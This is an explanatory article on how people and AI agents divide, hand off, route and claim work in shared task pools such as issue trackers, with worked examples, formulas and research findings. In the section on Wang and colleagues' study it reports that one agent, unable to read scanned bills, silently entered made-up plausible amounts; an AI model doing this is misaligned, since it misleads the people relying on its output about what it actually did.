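# Human-AI coordination in open task pools: when people and agents should hand off work

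## What an open task pool is and what a handoff transfers

An open task pool is a changing set of tasks that both people and AI agents take work from, such as an issue tracker, a moderation queue or a support desk. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a customer database, to carry out a task of several steps. A handoff occurs when a person passes all or part of a task to an agent, or an agent passes it to a person. Coordination in these pools largely consists of managing handoffs: who takes which task, when an agent should stop and ask, what happens to work that one side leaves half done, and how people check the work they get back. Research on these questions comes from operations research, machine learning, human-computer interaction and field studies of workplaces, which seldom cite one another.

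### The life of one task

A software project's issue tracker is a running list of bug reports and feature requests. Suppose a user reports that the program exports an empty spreadsheet whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The project is hosted on GitHub, a platform whose coding agent, Copilot, can take on issues alongside the developers.

When the report arrives, nobody owns it. A maintainer may read and sort it, or an automation may start the agent as soon as the issue opens, an option that GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes. (By default GitHub makes automations ignore events from people without write access to the code, so an outsider's report waits for a maintainer.)

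Somebody then claims the issue, marking it as their own so that nobody else starts it. A developer can assign the issue to herself or hand it off by assigning it to Copilot. The agent receives the title, the description and the existing comments, but GitHub warns that it does not see comments added to the issue after it is assigned. If the user writes an hour later that the fault only occurs on Windows, a developer has to repeat this on the pull request, the page where the agent's proposed changes await review.

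The agent works on a branch, a separate version of the code, so its changes don't affect the main version. Its session lasts at most 59 minutes, and no setting extends that limit, so somebody has to continue an unfinished fix. People can also intervene earlier. In Linear's issue tracker, for instance, a person can replace or remove the agent at any time, according to the company's *Assigning issues*.

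Partway through, the agent may find that the report doesn't say whether the export should keep the apostrophe or drop it. Senthil Nathan explains in *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK* that Linear tracks whether an agent's session is waiting for input, actively working, completed or errored. While the session is waiting for input, a person has to act next, whether or not that person has noticed.

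When Copilot finishes, it requests a review. GitHub's *Review Copilot output* explains that the reviewer can send the task back by mentioning the agent in a comment, or can push her own changes to the branch. If the project requires approvals, approval from the developer who assigned the task does not count, so a second person has to approve the work. A person then merges the fix into the main code and the issue closes.

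A closed task re-enters the pool if the user writes back that the export still fails. In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call this dimension of work "persistence". Some responsibilities close when the agent delivers its result, while others stay open until another person approves or until later events have played out. Persistence is different from how long the work takes. A long coding run can close on delivery, whereas a weekly check on a service may take a few minutes and still leave somebody responsible for a quarter.

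### What makes the pool open

"Open task pool" describes this setting and is not an established model. The nearest research field studies open agent systems, where "agent" means any participant, from firefighting robots to office workers. In *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023) distinguish agent openness (participants come and go), task openness (tasks appear and disappear) and type openness (participants' capabilities change). An issue tracker has all three. Developers join and quit, bug reports arrive and become obsolete, and a coding agent's capabilities change when a company changes the model behind it, even though nobody has joined or left.

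Participants in an open system can leave without telling anybody. When a participant leaves, the others lose its working relationships as well as its capabilities, and they may have to replan or even abandon a task, according to the researchers' project site, OASYS. Older work mostly avoided this problem. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), virtually all the studies it covered assumed a closed system, with a constant number of participants who all start together.

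Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, give task and agent openness a mathematical form. They begin with a Markov game, a model in which several participants act at once, their actions change a shared state with certain probabilities, and each participant collects rewards. An ordinary Markov game fixes the participants and their possible actions at the outset. In the open version, $N^t$ is the set of participants at time $t$, $X^t$ is the set of tasks, and a generator $\Psi$ rebuilds the game from a base model $M$ whenever either set changes:

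$$M^t = \Psi(M, X^t, N^t)$$

If a new task $x$ arrives, then $X^{t+1} = X^t \cup \{x\}$, and every participant gains the option of working on $x$. If participant $i$ leaves, then $N^{t+1} = N^t \setminus \{i\}$.

In an issue tracker with 40 open issues and five participants, each participant has 41 choices, since they can pick any issue or do nothing. A new bug report raises that to 42. If a developer then quits, the remaining four participants still have 42 choices each. A decision rule with a fixed list of 41 outputs cannot pick the new issue. PLATO, the learning method of Saleh Abadi and colleagues, avoids this problem by scoring whichever tasks are present and using the scores to choose among them.

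They tested it on simulated wildfires, where fires ignite and burn out and firefighters leave when their suppressant runs out. These tasks are much more clearly defined than those in an issue tracker. Each fire has a location, a size and only one possible response. The apostrophe bug is less clear, and the model has no participant who could be asked what the user meant.

Goals that the task leaves partly unstated are closer to what Xu and colleagues call work openness, which is how much an agent has to find out before and while it acts. This ranges from requests that supply every relevant file, tool and rule to requests where the agent must discover which files matter, who else has changed them and what it has permission to do. In a simulated banking task that they cite, a customer wants to unlock a card. The agent has to look up the policy and the card's status, discover that it can't unlock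 the card because of a security hold, and offer to pass the case to the security team. Requirements can also change gradually after work begins, which OASYS counts as task openness.

Openness comes in degrees. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) proposes measuring it by how much of the system someone must redesign when a member joins or leaves, and notes that perfectly open systems are rare in practice. By this measure, an issue tracker is fairly open but not completely. For example, before an agent can join Linear, the agent's developer has to request specific permissions, and the user who installs it has to choose which teams it can access.

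An open task pool differs from a fixed workflow. *Workflow Resource Patterns*, by Russell, ter Hofstede and colleagues, defines a workflow as a description of a business process detailed enough for software to execute directly. It is a graph of tasks, usually with one start and one end, and each case runs independently of the others. An insurer, for example, might always register a claim, assess it, approve it and then pay it. An open task pool such as the bug tracker has no predefined graph, and its tasks can affect each other. For example, fixing one bug may also remove another in the same file.

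Russell and colleagues' life cycle for a single work item still fits the tracker quite well. Software creates the item and either offers it to one or more workers or allocates it to one. The worker starts it and may then suspend, fail or complete it. The cycle has no state for an open question. The nearest state, "suspended", means that the worker has paused and intends to resume, but it does not record that somebody else owes an answer.

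### Four things that can move

Handoffs have different names depending on who starts them and when. Delegation is a handoff that a person starts by giving a task to an agent. Escalation is a handoff that an agent starts by asking a person to answer, decide or take over. In a takeover, a person steps into a task that an agent is still working on. (Workflow software uses some of the same words differently: in TIBCO's *Workflow Resource Patterns Support*, escalation means that the system sends an item to another worker to speed it up.)

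A handoff can transfer the work, the information needed to do it, the authority to decide, and the responsibility for the result. It often transfers some of these without the others, and many failed handoffs are easier to understand once it is clear which were missing.

| Handoff in the tracker | Work | Information | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation: a developer assigns the bug to Copilot | Moves to the agent | The agent gets the issue text and earlier comments | The agent may change one branch | Stays with people |
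| Escalation: an agent asks whether to keep the apostrophe | Stays with the agent, which waits | The answer goes to the agent | A person decides this one point | Stays with people |
| Takeover: a developer finishes the fix herself | Moves to the developer | She reconstructs it from the branch and the session log | She already had it | Stays with people |

Information flows in both directions between people and agents. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the agent runs the whole task and calls on a person as it would call on a piece of software. The agent does this when it lacks a capability, needs authority, or needs information that only the person has, such as a private constraint or a taste in hotels. When planning a trip, the system asked the traveller to settle the trade-off between cost and comfort.

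Authority is the easiest of the four to see, because platforms record it as permissions. GitHub lets Copilot push changes to a single branch and reserves approving and merging for people. It also treats the agent like an outside contributor, so the project's automated workflows, including its tests, do not run on the agent's code until a person with write access approves them. GitHub requires this approval because the workflows may hold passwords or access tokens, but the wait means the agent learns later that its fix fails the tests. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators drop the approval, which gives the agent more authority without changing its work.

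Companies differ in how they describe responsibility. Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines and SDK* (July 2025) introduced an arrangement in which an issue keeps a human assignee and the agent joins as a contributor. Senthil Nathan explains that before the change, an agent sometimes had dozens of issues assigned to it with no visible person behind them, so a colleague who disagreed with its work did not know whom to talk to. Linear had considered giving agents sub-issues, but a sub-issue has its own status and owner, which would have loosened the tie to the responsible person. Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* state that "the final responsibility should always remain with a human."

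By contrast, Atlassian's *Your Jira board just got a new kind of teammate* treats agents as responsible for work in Jira, a competing tracker. Agents appear in the assignee field beside people, and the company promises users that they will know "which agent is responsible for which project or task." Xu and colleagues also describe an agent as accountable for delegated work.

They disagree partly because they define accountability differently. For Xu and colleagues, it means checking the agent's result against the request, which is possible with any agent. For Linear, it means having someone who can answer for the result, explain it to a colleague and fix it next week. An agent whose session ended after 59 minutes can't easily do that. A team that uses Jira's assignee field can still name a responsible person, but it has to remember to do so.

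### Autonomy and initiative

Handoffs also differ in how much freedom they give the agent. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) uses two dimensions, autonomy and initiative. Autonomy is how independently the AI system operates, which Weiss ties to the scope of its task. Initiative is whether the system waits for a person or acts on its own.

When an agent has little autonomy and little initiative, a person directs each step. Weiss calls this instruction, as when a developer asks Copilot to rename one function. He calls high autonomy with low initiative delegation, where the agent fixes the whole bug, but only after somebody assigns it. Assistance combines low autonomy with high initiative, as when an agent watches the tracker and suggests a label for each new issue without being asked. In co-creation, which combines high autonomy with high initiative, an agent would look for weak spots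 in the code, propose its own tasks and work on them while a developer steers.

Weiss derives these design patterns by argument and reports no experiment on them. He also assumes that the user is an expert in the field and has already decided to involve AI. In an open pool, that decision comes up again with each new task, and when a person or agent claims a task, it is often unclear whether a mixed team will do better than people or agents alone.

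The autonomy scale also combines scope, authority and initiative, which the tracker keeps separate. Copilot can have a wide enough scope to write an entire feature but no authority to merge any of it. An automation that starts the agent at night without a person increases the agent's initiative but doesn't change the approval required in the morning. How autonomous an agent is therefore depends on which of the three is meant.

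### Earlier versions of the question

Dividing work between people and machines, which human-factors engineers call function allocation, was a problem long before AI agents. In a well-known early example, Paul Fitts's 1951 report on air traffic control listed what people and machines each did better. Such a list suits cases where a designer divides the work once, before anyone uses the system.

Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on mixed-initiative interaction considered how control and initiative can shift between person and machine while a system is running. Tang and colleagues write that it formalises how these shifts depend on context, uncertainty and expected utility (the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and that later models of when an agent should ask a person use the same factors. Research on adjustable autonomy likewise lets the machine's degree of independence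 change during operation.

Stepping in at short notice was also difficult before coding agents existed. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) analyse a military scenario in which a swarm of drones watches the surroundings of a small base. The drones plan their own flights and choose what to report, so in quiet times the commander has little to do and knows little about the situation. When the drones meet something they cannot handle, the commander has to catch up quickly and then decide. Drawing on earlier research, van Diggelen and colleagues name three requirements for such coordination: common ground (shared beliefs about the situation and the goal), the ability to predict one another's actions, and the ability to redirect one another. The user's comment about Windows never reached Copilot, which is a small failure of common ground.

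## When dividing work between people and agents beats either alone

A mixed team achieves complementarity when it does better than both the people alone and the agents alone. This is a stricter standard than improving people's performance. Suppose a developer fixes 60% of bugs on her own and 70% with an agent's help, while the agent fixes 80% by itself. The agent has helped her, but it would have fixed more bugs without her. Many studies compare the team only with people alone, so they cannot show whether it also does better than the agents alone.

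### A pool of 100 tasks

Suppose a pool contains 60 tasks of type A, such as bug reports with exact steps for reproducing the fault, and 40 of type B, such as vague complaints. The agent gets 95% of type A right but only 50% of type B. A person gets 85% of type A right and 80% of type B.

| Who does the work | Type A right (of 60) | Type B right (of 40) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 57 | 20 | 77 |
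| Person alone | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| Split by type: A to the agent, B to the person | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Random split: 60 tasks to the agent, 40 to the person | about 55 | about 25 | about 79 |

When tasks are split by type, the person and agent together get six more right than the person alone. A random split also gives the agent 60 tasks, but about 24 of them are type B, so the two together get fewer right than the person alone. The gain therefore depends on someone being able to tell the types apart.

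Let $\alpha$ be the share of type A tasks that go to the agent, and $\beta$ the share of type B tasks that do. The expected number of right results is then

$$R = 83 + 6\alpha - 12\beta$$

Moving a type A task from the person to the agent adds 0.10 correct results on average, while moving a type B task loses 0.30. There are 60 type A tasks and 40 type B tasks, so the team beats the person alone only if $\alpha$ is more than twice $\beta$. If both types are labeled correctly with the same probability, that probability has to exceed two thirds. At 80%, the team gets about 85 tasks right and achieves less than half of the possible gain. A wrong label loses 0.30 correct results on average for a type B task and 0.10 for a type A task, so a doubtful task should usually go to the person.

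Tasks in a real tracker are harder to sort, because a vague complaint may need only a one-line fix while a precise report may involve half the program. The example also leaves out process loss, the time and errors that coordination adds when people and agents share a workspace.

For any number of types, let $w_i$ be the share of tasks that are of type $i$, $a_i$ the agent's accuracy on them and $p_i$ the person's. Sorting by type beats the better of the two when

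$$\sum_i w_i \max(a_i, p_i) > \max\left(\sum_i w_i a_i,\ \sum_i w_i p_i\right)$$

Assigning each type of task to whoever is better at it is more accurate than using either the person or the agent alone only if the agent is better on at least one type and the person is better on at least one other. If either is better on every type, giving that one all the work is just as accurate.

### When routing helps

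Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, study this kind of routing for any mix of workers, including people, AI systems, and people with AI assistance. They divide tasks into regions, which correspond to types A and B, and define the "appropriateness" of routing as

$$\text{App} = \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the share of correct results when every task goes to the most accurate worker for its region, and $C_{\text{rand}}$ is the share when each task goes to a random worker. In the pool of 100 tasks, $C_{\max}$ is 0.89 and $C_{\text{rand}}$ is 0.80, the average of 0.77 and 0.83, so App is about 1.11. If all workers were equally accurate in every region, App would be 1 and routing could not raise accuracy.

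The paper's main conclusion is that routing helps only when workers differ in performance or cost. The part about performance follows almost directly from the definition. The theorem shows only that, for some pools, App is at least as large as the workers' dissimilarity, which is the largest ratio between two workers' accuracies in any region. In the pool of 100 tasks, App is well below this ratio, which is 1.6 (80% against 50% on type B).

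App also uses a lenient baseline, random routing. If a new model raised the agent's accuracy on type B to 85%, the agent would beat the person on both types, and giving it every task would match the best routing. App would still be about 1.05, because random routing gives half the tasks to the weaker worker. An App above 1 therefore doesn't prove complementarity, which requires the case Bhatt and colleagues call "varying", where different workers lead in different regions.

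Routing can be useful even when one worker is best at everything, because that worker may not be available. The framework can exclude workers who are busy or whom a rule bars from the task, and choose among the rest. For example, a law may reserve high-risk decisions for people.

In one experiment, 80 people answered maths questions and could hand off any question to an AI model or a simulated human helper. Those who chose freely got 58% right, compared with about 60% in an earlier group that had no help, so people gained nothing from having the choice. They got about 61% with suggestions about whom to use, and 65.2% when the system also forced them to hand off the next question in any category where they had just made a mistake.

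### What experiments found about mixed teams

Experiments from before the current generation of agents mostly did not find that people and AI together beat the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

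The result depended on the kind of task. In what Vaccaro and colleagues call decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19). Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so there could be no gain, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

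Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

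These experiments hardly tested the division of work that an open task pool allows. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis is therefore much better evidence against having a person make the final decision on every task with the AI's input than against dividing the tasks between people and AI.

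The same researchers have since automated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes, less than 9%, come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this newer research doesn't show whether the person was needed. The drop from −0.23 in the earlier analysis to −0.35 is weak evidence that teams are getting worse, since the two analyses cover different experiments and their intervals overlap.

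Combinations did better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is consistent with the calculation for the 100-task pool, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Their checks on the agents' reading covered 30 papers at each stage.

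### Dividing one task into steps

A team can also divide a single task. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired 48 people, three for each task, and ran four agent setups on all 16: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two models. Software then grouped the clicks, keystrokes and screenshots into steps that the researchers could compare.

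People and agents followed similar steps (83% matched), but the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design. The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than people's. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it entered made-up but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model.

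Wang and colleagues propose dividing work by how easily a program can do it. Agents should take readily programmable steps, such as cleaning a spreadsheet. People should take less programmable steps, such as reading scanned bills, which depend on seeing and have no reliable programmed solution. Half-programmable steps, such as designing a logo, fall in between because code could produce the result, but not directly. The researchers leave open how agents should approach these. A team can use the levels to divide steps before work starts, though the boundaries can change. When the researchers gave an agent a record of how people had handled the bills, it read them one at a time and completed the task correctly.

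The evidence that such a split works is thin. Manus failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't get past finding the files. In a second run, a person found and collected the files, and Manus then produced a correct spreadsheet, finishing the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. Wang and colleagues report this figure for the data-analysis tasks that Manus had failed, but this task is their only example. The test was also favourable because the first failure had already shown which step to give to the person. In a live pool, somebody would have to predict that step or let the agent fail first.

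Among the hired workers, those who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those without AI, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug its output. But people used AI in only about a quarter of the 48 sessions and gave it the whole task in about a quarter of those, so the slowdown figure is based on roughly three sessions.

The difference in price can matter more than the difference in accuracy. Bhatt and colleagues' rule divides each worker's expected accuracy by its cost and picks the highest ratio. With a person at $24.79 and an agent at $2.39, the agent's ratio on type B tasks would be about six times the person's, so the rule would assign every task to the agent, and 77 results would be right. This happens because the ratio leaves out the value of a right result. On type B tasks, the person costs $22.40 more and is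 right 30 percentage points more often, so hiring the person pays off once a right result is worth more than about $75.

### Comparing teams with agents alone

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, tested teams on a wider range of professional work. They paired 93 freelancers at random with one of five agents on tasks from the freelancers' own occupations, and collected 386 sessions on 165 tasks. AI judges scored each result from 0 to 100. To separate the agent's contribution from the person's, Shao and colleagues modelled the score $y$ as

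$$y = s_A + s_H + \epsilon$$

where $s_A$ is the agent's skill at collaborating, $s_H$ is the person's, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. If somebody scores well with every agent, the model credits the person and not the agents she happened to get. But the formula has no term for how hard a task is, so a person who draws easy tasks may look more skilled than she is.

The agents that did best alone did not do best with people. Of the three agents that run in a terminal, Gemini CLI scored highest alone (79.4), followed by Codex (78.0) and Claude Code (77.2). With people, the order of these three reversed. Claude Cowork, which uses the same model as Claude Code but has a graphical interface, ranked first overall. Under the formula, the probability that Cowork was better than Claude Code was above 99.9%, but when Shao and colleagues repeatedly resampled their sessions, Cowork came first only 71%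 of the time.

Whether a person improved on the agent depended heavily on the person. Teams with people in the top quarter for estimated skill beat the same agent working alone 74% of the time, while teams with people in the bottom quarter did so only 27% of the time. These percentages exaggerate how well a manager could pick good collaborators in advance, because the skill estimates come from the same sessions. Familiarity with language models, which people reported beforehand, had a correlation of only about 0.30 with estimated skill. CollabSkill also didn't have anyone do the tasks without an agent, so it can't show whether teams beat people working alone, which is the other half of the test for complementarity.

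Upwork, the freelance marketplace where both research teams found their workers, reported that help from experts raised agents' completion rates by up to 70% on more than 300 simple client projects (Upwork, 2025). The company has an interest in this result because it sells freelancers' work and, according to eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans* (2025), is building an agent called Uma to decide which parts of a job need a person. Upwork says the findings validate its "core thesis" about people and AI working together.

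The 70% is the best case and appears to be a relative increase. In data science, for example, VentureBeat reports that the model Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of projects alone and 93% with feedback, a gain of 29 percentage points, or 45% in relative terms. In writing, translation and marketing, the gains were at most 17 points. Each round of feedback took a person about 20 minutes. Nearly all the projects cost under $500, and such jobs account for less than 6% of the value of work sold on the platform.

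Upwork's figures are reasonable evidence that feedback helped the agents of 2025, but they can't show that people and agents together beat either alone. Upwork chose projects that freelancers had already completed and clients had paid for, so people alone had succeeded on nearly all of them. Its cost comparison is more useful for a task pool. As eWeek summarises it, agents alone made sense for the cheapest tasks, agents with human feedback for mid-value ones, and people for the most valuable. The $75 threshold above is consistent with this, since a person's extra accuracy is worth more on tasks where a correct result is more valuable.

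### When the agent is better at everything

In the pool of 100 tasks, the gain from splitting the work shrinks and then disappears as the agent gets better at type B. The split gets 89 tasks right regardless of the agent's accuracy on type B, because the person does all of those tasks. With 65% accuracy on type B, the agent alone gets 83 right, the same as the person alone. At 80% it gets 89 right, the same as the split, and at 85% it gets 91.

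That still leaves nine tasks wrong. If the person's mistakes are independent of the agent's, the person would have got about seven of those nine right. Sorting tasks by type won't identify them, because the agent is now better at both types. Somebody would have to recognise which individual tasks the agent is about to get wrong.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried to do this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception, and collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. They then tested routing on 952 of the questions, where the model got 68.9% right and the people's majority answers were right on 49.9%. People led on only one of the eight datasets, by 83.3% to 81.7% on 60 questions, so sending that whole dataset to people would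 have gained just one right answer.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have reached about 78% accuracy. The best method sent a question to people when their confidence was high and the model's was low. It reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. The method mostly failed because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

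Showing people the model's two most likely answers didn't solve the problem either. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But the clear improvement came on questions the model already had right, and the gain on those it had wrong was small and could have been due to chance.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found signs that people and the model notice different things. In the deception tests, people caught social manipulation and patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. The participants had no special expertise, and experts might have corrected more of the model's mistakes. A stronger model would probably have made fewer mistakes for people to correct.

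Dividing work by type doesn't improve accuracy when the agent is more accurate than people on every type. Gains on individual tasks are still possible but hard to achieve. In that case, giving a person the final decision on every task could make results worse, if the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis holds.

Including a person can still help when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that average accuracy doesn't capture this difference in fields such as radiology. In the pool, the improved agent gets nine tasks wrong and the person gets 17 wrong. If one of the agent's mistakes deletes customer data and does as much harm as 20 ordinary ones, the agent's mistakes do as much harm as 28 ordinary ones, compared with 17 for the person if all of the person's mistakes are ordinary. A person who checks only for that kind of serious mistake could therefore be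 more useful than one who redoes a random sample of the agent's work.

People may also add things that aren't in the instructions. When Wang and colleagues asked for a company web page, two of the three people made one that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made one only for laptops. The instructions didn't mention phones, so a grader who checked the pages only against the instructions would have missed this difference. An agent can learn to build for phones by default, but it is harder for any agent to work out what nobody has decided yet, such as whether the spreadsheet export should keep the apostrophe in a customer's name.

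## How tasks are assigned or claimed

Splitting the pool of 100 tasks by type produced six more correct results because somebody sent each task to the worker who was better at that type. In a live tracker, tasks arrive at any time, workers are often busy, and nobody knows exactly how accurate each worker is. A manager can assign the tasks, workers can claim them from a shared board or bid for them, or each worker can watch what the others are doing and pick something else.

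| Mechanism | Information it needs | Who decides | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | All tasks, and each worker's skills and availability | One manager, either a person or an agent | The manager misjudges a worker or holds up the work |
| Claiming | Each task's current status | The worker who takes the task | Two workers take the same task, or a worker stops and the claim remains |
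| Bidding | Each worker's estimate of its own cost and chance of success | Whoever announced the task | A worker overstates its ability and wins |
| Inference | What the other workers are visibly doing | Each worker separately | One action fits several tasks, so workers guess wrong and collide |

### A manager that assigns

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, propose a manager agent, an AI system that breaks a goal into tasks and assigns them to people and other agents. They describe the situation it manages as a state:

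$$s = \langle G, W, C, X, U \rangle$$

$G$ is a graph of the tasks and their dependencies, $W$ lists the workers with their skills, availability and cost, $C$ holds the messages so far, and $X$ holds the documents and code that workers have produced. $U$ is how much the person who set the goal cares about speed, cost and quality. The manager may not see all of this, and may have to infer $U$, which can change during the work.

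At each step, the manager can inspect a task, change the graph, assign a task or send a message. For the apostrophe bug, it might create three tasks: decide whether the export should keep the apostrophe, write the fix, and test it. It would assign the decision to a person and hold the other two tasks until that person decided.

Masters and colleagues tested managers built on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, in 20 simulated workflows with AI workers and simulated people. A manager that reasoned before each action and assigned tasks as it went averaged 0.31 on goal completion. Another manager matched every task to the workers' skill descriptions at the start, did no further planning, and scored 0.50. A manager restricted to randomly drawn types of action scored 0.14.

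The step-by-step manager completed about 80% of the tasks it created, which suggests that many of them contributed little to the goal. It also took an average of 46.9 hours per workflow, because tasks had to wait for people to finish earlier ones. Assigning everything upfront was much faster in 16 of the 20 workflows, but it followed the workflow's rules less closely (0.48 against 0.59). Upfront assignment had its largest advantage in goal completion in action-heavy work such as marketing campaigns. The step-by-step manager followed the rules better in contract negotiation and other document-heavy work.

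Real people might have objected to a bad assignment or swapped tasks among themselves, and newer models may manage better. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that more active management produces better results.

A central system can also decide how a person and an AI should share a task. HAAS, a system by Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *HAAS*, starts by scoring each subtask from 0 to 1 on repetitiveness ($r$), technical depth ($\tau$), creativity ($c$), ambiguity ($a$) and human interaction ($h$). It combines the scores into an "AI affinity":

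$$\alpha_{AI} = 0.35r + 0.25\tau + 0.20(1-c) + 0.10(1-a) + 0.10(1-h)$$

Writing boilerplate code scores 0.76, while interviewing stakeholders scores 0.23. If the apostrophe bug has $r = 0.3$, $\tau = 0.5$, $c = 0.2$, $a = 0.2$ and $h = 0.1$, its affinity is 0.56. If the bug report doesn't say what the export should do, ambiguity might rise to 0.9, but affinity would only fall to 0.49. HAAS classes both 0.56 and 0.49 as "balanced". But in the pool of 100 tasks, vagueness cut the agent's accuracy from 95% to 50%, so a team with that kind of agent would need to give ambiguity much more weight.

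HAAS then picks one of five modes. In Human-Only, the person works alone, and in Autonomous, the AI works alone. In Copilot, the person leads and the AI assists. In Peer, they contribute about equally. In Supervised, the AI leads and the person validates its work before anyone uses it.

Rules come first. A rule might reserve regulatory reviews for people, or forbid Autonomous on risky tasks. Within the modes that the rules leave open, a learning algorithm tries different ones and favours those that have worked well. One version, UCB1, picks the mode with the highest value of

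$$Q_k + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}}$$

where $Q_k$ is the average reward from mode $k$, $n_k$ is how often the system has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $C$ controls how much it experiments. Suppose that after 20 debugging tasks, Supervised has averaged 0.60 over 16 tries and Copilot 0.55 over four. With $C = 0.2$, Supervised gets about 0.69 and Copilot 0.72, so the next task goes to Copilot, whose record is still short. Learning therefore costs something, since some tasks go to a worse mode while the system finds out which is better.

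The reward also reflects the organisation's priorities. In the main tests, well-being made up 40% of it, quality 30%, time 20% and cost 10%. A company that cared only about cost would train the same algorithm to make different assignments.

Pelechano and colleagues tested increasingly strict rules in simulations with one person and one AI. In a standard software project, requiring supervision of all high-impact tasks eliminated autonomous work, which had been 55.5% of the total, but raised the cost per feature from about €161 to €199. In manufacturing, similar rules lowered the cost per batch from about €147 to €139 and reduced fatigue. Across eight scenarios, having no rules was cheapest in four and these stricter rules in the other four. When the learner had twice as long to adapt, moderate rules did better than no rules in both standard scenarios.

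These numbers come from a model that calculates work quality from the same five scores that describe the subtasks, so the model assumes that the scores predict performance and can't test whether they do. HAAS is useful for comparing rules under stated assumptions, but a team would need its own results to check those assumptions.

### Claiming from a shared board

On a shared board, workers can take tasks without waiting for a manager. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) describe a board that their company, Corvic, built for its AI agents and the people who work with them. Each task has an identifier, topic, priority, status, free-text description, list of assigned agents, and record of who has posted to it and when. Its status can be planned, waiting, in progress, done or failed.

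To claim a task, an agent finds one that nobody has taken, posts it again with itself as the assignee, and changes the status to in progress. When it finishes, it adds the result and marks the task done. An agent that needs this result can watch the task and stop running until the board notifies it of a change.

Notifications save agents from repeatedly checking the board. In a simulated 24-hour wait, an agent that checked every 15 minutes used about 152,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), while an agent using the board's notifications used about 920. A simple script that called the agent when the job ended used only about 210, so the board's main benefit is the shared record. Notifications can also fail. Corvic uses a language model to match events, such as a finished data job, to the tasks waiting for them. In a simulation, the model never sent an alert for the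 wrong task, but it missed nine of 250 events, and each miss would leave an agent waiting.

The board doesn't prevent duplicate claims. Suppose agents A and B both read the apostrophe bug's task at 10:00, when nobody has claimed it. A posts its claim at 10:01. B posts its own at 10:02, using the copy it read at 10:00. Since each post replaces the whole task, B's post erases A's claim, and both agents may go on to write a fix.

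Hunt and colleagues suggest that a claim should succeed only if the assignee field hasn't changed since the agent read it. B's claim would then fail, and B could pick another task. In the meantime, one of their standard patterns prevents the collision by letting only a planner assign tasks, but agents have to wait for the planner again.

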